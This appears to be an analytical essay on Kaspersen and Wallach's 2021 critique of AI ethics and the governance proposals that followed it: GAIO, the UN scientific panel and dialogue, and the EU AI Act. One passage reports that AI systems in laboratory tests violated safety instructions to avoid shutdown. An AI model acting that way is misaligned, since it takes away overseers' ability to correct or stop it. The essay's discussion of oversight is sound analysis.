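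The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. The only real hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants. In the last and largest experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

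This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. It is weaker evidence about long exposure, because reading five headlines is different from following the news for several years. A survey of public concern also can't show whether existential risk takes money and time away from other work at foundations and in parliaments, the question Kaspersen and Wallach went on to ask in 2022. A foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time, so this could happen even if the public can worry about both the future and the present.

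In any case, the term "far-horizon" is less apt now than it was in 2021. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people know about managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It lists malicious use, for example in biotechnology and cyberattacks, and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the United Nations press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

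The panel discusses the danger of a catastrophe alongside sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and discrimination, as something governments need to deal with now. It doesn't predict a catastrophe or give a probability for one. Still, Kaspersen and Wallach's division between "hypothetical risks of future AI" and "real and imminent risks" is harder to defend now than it was in 2021.

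### Correlation, understanding and bad purchases

The fourth claim is about both AI and its buyers. Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that AI systems "may be brilliant at identifying correlations but do not understand causation or consequences". They added that extrapolating and memorising patterns is very different from understanding a problem.

This no longer holds as a general account of AI. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that this came much earlier than many experts had predicted. Contestants must write full proofs, and the problems are new each year, so a system can't succeed by memorising the answers.

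AI systems have kept scoring higher on tests. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel describes the wider change as a shift from passive pattern recognition to active reasoning.

The old description still fits many of the systems Kaspersen and Wallach had in mind. A program that scores patients by their predicted costs works from correlations, and that doesn't change when a different system proves a theorem. Even very capable models can produce fluent but false statements. But it was a mistake to treat a limit of particular systems as a limit of AI in general.

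The complaint that buyers take whatever is on offer doesn't depend on that limit. The pandemic, the essay's own example, produced many systems that nobody should have bought. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of Covid-19 prediction models in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. In a later update they assessed 606 models or tests of models, most of them meant to predict how ill a patient would become. They judged 545 to be at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. "Bias" here means flaws in a study that make its results untrustworthy, usually too few patients or poor testing of the model.

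The review's findings are damning about the models on offer, but they are only indirect evidence about buyers. The review covered published studies, and a hospital that used none of the 545 models would have done nothing wrong. Many of the models were also ordinary statistical formulas that few people would call AI.

The UN panel gives examples closer to actual use. Machine translation into and out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A clinic that relied on such translations could kill someone, even if the same software worked well in French. In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics could already treat them.

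An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye is perhaps the most useful case for a buyer, because it shows that practice scores can be a misleading measure of a chatbot's success. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test of what they had learned. A version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test results.

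## What did the authors propose, how was it received, and what came of it?

### The essay's proposals

Kaspersen and Wallach put most of their proposals in the last sentence of their Carnegie Council essay. They want to build on existing expertise to speed up AI ethics initiatives, start a "new dialogue", let everyone concerned take a meaningful part, find practical ways to make AI transparent, assign responsibility, and stop AI from driving inequality. Earlier in the essay, they call for civic education and regret the lack of a shared vocabulary and agreed measures.

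These are reasonable aims, but a reader couldn't tell from the essay whether anyone had met them. Kaspersen and Wallach don't say who the "we" in the last sentence is, what those people should do first, or by when. Nobody has much reason to object to a new dialogue, but a more useful proposal might have been that health regulators should make anyone who sells a program for ranking patients publish what the program predicts. Companies and hospitals would know what that required of them, and some would object.

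Leaving out such detail is common in short opinion pieces, and fine when the aim is to get readers to notice a problem. It matters more here because Kaspersen and Wallach's main complaint was that talk about ethics doesn't lead to action. The World Economic Forum version is titled as an explanation of how to "make real impact", but it goes only slightly further. In it, they ask for "culpability" as well as responsibility, which suggests that someone should answer for the harm AI does, but they don't say who would hold that person to account.

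### A small response

Few people responded in print. Besides the World Economic Forum version, there was an excerpt, titled *Why Are We Failing at AI Ethics?*, on The Living Library, a website that collects writing about innovation in governance. The website added no comment, and the excerpt leaves out the closing proposals and the claim that technology companies control many public services.

In May 2022 NAB Amplify, a website of the US National Association of Broadcasters, published Adrian Pennington's article about the essay. Pennington (2022) mostly retells the essay, often in its own words, and shares Kaspersen and Wallach's worry about who controls AI. But Pennington finds them patronising about the public and calls their solution "somewhat wishy-washy", attributing that criticism to Neil Raden, who had reviewed the essay for the technology site diginomica. Pennington summarises the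 solution as urging everyone, including Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google, to take ethics more seriously and to educate the public more openly, though the essay names none of these companies.

Pennington also quotes Raden as saying that the essay hadn't set off alarm bells but "more like a whimper from parties fixated on the word 'ethics'", and that these parties lacked a broader understanding of current AI. Pennington takes this to mean that the essay didn't have its intended effect. Raden may have been criticising the people who responded as much as the essay, and the quotation is too short to show what Raden thought of the whole argument.

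Scholars seem to have paid the essay little attention. Searches of PubMed and the open web found no academic work that cites it, though a citation index might list some. The lack of debate left Kaspersen and Wallach with little outside help in making their proposals more precise.

### From general aims to a framework

Kaspersen and Wallach returned to the subject in Carnegie Council's *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset of AI* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. This time they asked who wins and loses when organisations deploy AI throughout the economy. They took up Wallach's argument from May 2021 that all the gains from automating a job go to the owners of capital, and contrasted this with earlier industrial revolutions, when workers shared the gains through better jobs and wages.

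The claim that owners get all the gains is too strong, and the article gives no figures. Customers gain when automation lowers prices, and some employees who use AI well may earn more. The argument would work just as well if the article claimed only that owners gain most.

The article's remedies are still questions, but they are better questions than those of 2021. Kaspersen and Wallach ask what kind of tax would discourage companies from replacing workers, and which policies would redistribute goods and services to people who lose their jobs to AI. A finance ministry could try to answer these. In the 2021 essay they had asked for transparency and responsibility, but they now wrote that prioritising transparency and accountability "is insufficient". They worried about "governance invisibility cloaks", guidelines that appear to deal with an ethical problem while letting people ignore it.

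They also argued that the people who research, develop and deploy AI are "the front line of defense", because most legislators may not understand systems such as ChatGPT and would feel political pressure to promote innovation even if they did. That role demands a lot of employees who have as little authority as the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

By July 2023 Kaspersen and Wallach were looking to international institutions instead. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) came out of a collaboration with the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. It drew on two expert workshops, which UNESCO hosted in Paris and the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, hosted in Geneva. The Council notes that taking part in a workshop didn't imply endorsing the framework. The framework has five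 components:

1. A neutral technical organisation would work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance around the world, and would keep reassessing them.
2. A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would report in a standard form on the AI systems that organisations release and use, as close to real time as possible.
3. A governance body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards. UN agencies could help to set it up.
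4. A toolbox for assessment and certification would show whether systems meet the standards. Companies that develop AI systems, or the tools for assessing them, couldn't carry out the assessments.
5. Free technical tools, built into software or hardware, would help with transparency and audits. The framework calls this "regulation in a box".

GAIO is the most detailed of the five. It would keep four registries. One would record harmful incidents, and a second would list new applications and, where possible, those experts expect soon. A third would hold the history of AI systems, including tests, updates and the experience of countries that had used them. The fourth would record where data, code and models came from. GAIO would also publish an annual report with scenarios for technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

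Other hospitals could have learned from the incident registry that the health-care program Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated illness in Black patients. A new buyer could have checked the history registry to see whether the manufacturer had fixed the fault. Countries without the experts to test such a program themselves could use both registries. Kaspersen and Wallach complained in 2021 about people who deploy systems they don't understand, and a registry would help those people more than civic education would.

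The framework is also much firmer with companies than the essay is. It describes their technical help as essential and their suggestions about norms as welcome, but gives them "no final role" in setting the norms, enforcing them or deciding who gets the tools. However, companies hold most of the information the registries need, and the framework doesn't specify who could make them hand it over.

Its writers admit that it "begs countless questions", and they leave open how these bodies would be run and kept neutral, how political and technical disagreements would be settled, and how any harm would be remedied. In Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), Wallach and Kaspersen say that GAIO should start immediately, while enforcement may take longer. That order is realistic, but it would leave GAIO dependent on voluntary reports at first. The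 uneven record of the White House commitments suggests that companies would report selectively.

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, a separate paper by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, deals with this problem a little better. It models its observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has given governments scientific information for climate policy since 1988, though the observatory would have to work much faster. It would concentrate on facts and analysis, offer governments model laws, and leave the decisions to them. Its registry would cover the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake.

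Ideally, GAIO would also set rules that let outsiders examine models, and it could encourage whistleblowers with incentives like those the US government offers. Employees can reveal what a company left out of its report, but this works only if the law protects them. Mulgan and colleagues were wary of the UN's record on digital technology, writing that the UN had created many committees and panels, "often with grand titles, but generally with little effect".

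Kaspersen and Wallach sent both proposals to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy in September 2023. Their submission, Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), also includes Kaspersen's list of 17 interim measures, which she calls "middleware", after software that lets different computer systems work together. The measures would connect existing efforts until states agreed on binding rules, ideally in a treaty.

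The most interesting idea is a "technology passport", which expert reviewers would stamp when an AI system met set criteria at key moments, such as when it took in new data, connected to another system or acquired a new purpose. This directly addresses the essay's complaint that ethical debate covers too little of the life cycle. However, Kaspersen's examples all concern existing systems, so reviewers could still get involved too late, after someone had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

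Kaspersen also gives civic education more substance by proposing that companies be required to explain how their systems work, who built them and for what purpose. Her proposal for a standing council of global technology firms, which would meet every quarter, is less convincing. She expects it to help prevent undue concentration of power, but it's hard to see how regular meetings of the most powerful firms would do that.

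The submission warns against proposals that "limit their thrust to admirable objectives", and the 2021 essay fits that description. It also includes the abstract of a paper in which Wallach, Anka Reuel and Kaspersen argue that soft law can help shape AI while governments are slow to agree on binding international rules. Their argument is close to Marchant's 2021 defence of soft law.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

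In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with some of GAIO's functions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 will lead to a first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations. The other body is the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

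The panel's reports resemble the annual report that GAIO would have published, and the dialogue resembles the global debate it would have organised. The two UN bodies otherwise have little in common with GAIO. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains, and neither body keeps an incident registry, certifies AI systems or enforces rules. A registry would need new information from the companies and hospitals that use AI, certification would need inspectors with access to the systems, and enforcement would need states to give someone power over companies in their territory.

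There's no good evidence that the 2023 proposals led to the panel. Kaspersen and Wallach tried to influence the UN through their submission to the envoy, but it doesn't establish that they succeeded. According to the Carnegie Council's page for the paper by Mulgan and colleagues, Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, refers to GAIO in the 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*, so someone close to the UN knew of the idea. The proposals and the panel could also be similar because both drew on the IPCC, an obvious model for a scientific panel that advises governments.

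Some critics think the panel is too weakly designed. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says governments adopted a vague resolution because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. The resolution didn't explain how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. The IPCC, by contrast, has a plenary of all member states that decides such matters, including policies on conflicts of interest.

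Those policies matter because four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The 2023 framework wouldn't necessarily exclude them, since the panel assesses evidence rather than setting norms. A panel without industry scientists would probably know less about the most advanced systems. But governments have good reason to want to know when a member should stay out of a discussion about an employer's products.

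Oweke also points out that the AI panel gives up some scientific scrutiny for speed. It reports every year and can issue thematic briefs in between, while the IPCC takes six to seven years over a cycle of reports, which leaves time for extensive review. The faster schedule seems right for AI, because a report that took six years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, makes a more basic objection. The panel warns that a few firms and countries control AI, but it also wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which requires investment from many of the same firms. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A proposed Global AI Fund could create the same dependence if technology companies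 supply the computing power and training.

McNeil is right that access to AI and control over it are different goals. The 2023 framework has a similar weakness, because its free tools would depend on help from companies. Still, access can be worth having without control. The patients in India whose sight was saved after AI screening benefited regardless of who owned the technology.

The Geneva dialogue exposed disagreements about what governance is for. EJIL: Talk! reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights in their statements. Participants often called for coordination but said little about which forum should provide it. The most promising areas of agreement were access to the technology and the ability to govern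 it.

The dialogue's first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A global registry or an enforcement body would require agreement on all three. The next dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They also have to seek "common understandings" among governments before the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, is reviewed in September 2027.

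The dialogue includes far more countries than earlier forums such as the G7. But Kaspersen and Wallach wanted vulnerable people to take part in decisions, and the dialogue has made few so far. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that participants in Geneva wanted a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, much the same thing Kaspersen and Wallach had asked for nearly five years earlier.

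### Binding law

The European Union has gone further towards enforceable rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, months before the essay, and the final law appeared in July 2024. It regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the law applied in part as of October 2026 and was due to take full effect in 2028.

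That date reflects a delay introduced in 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that organisations got 16 more months to meet the main duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, for eight categories of high-risk systems. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. This helps someone talking to a chatbot, but it probably wouldn't help a patient whom a program scores in the background.

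The amendment also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly bought Brussels time. People who want stronger protection have their own reason to dislike the delay, since the main duties for high-risk uses in employment and justice, two fields that worried Kaspersen and Wallach in 2021, will now start six years after the essay.

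The United States has no comparable federal law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but Congress had passed none of them.
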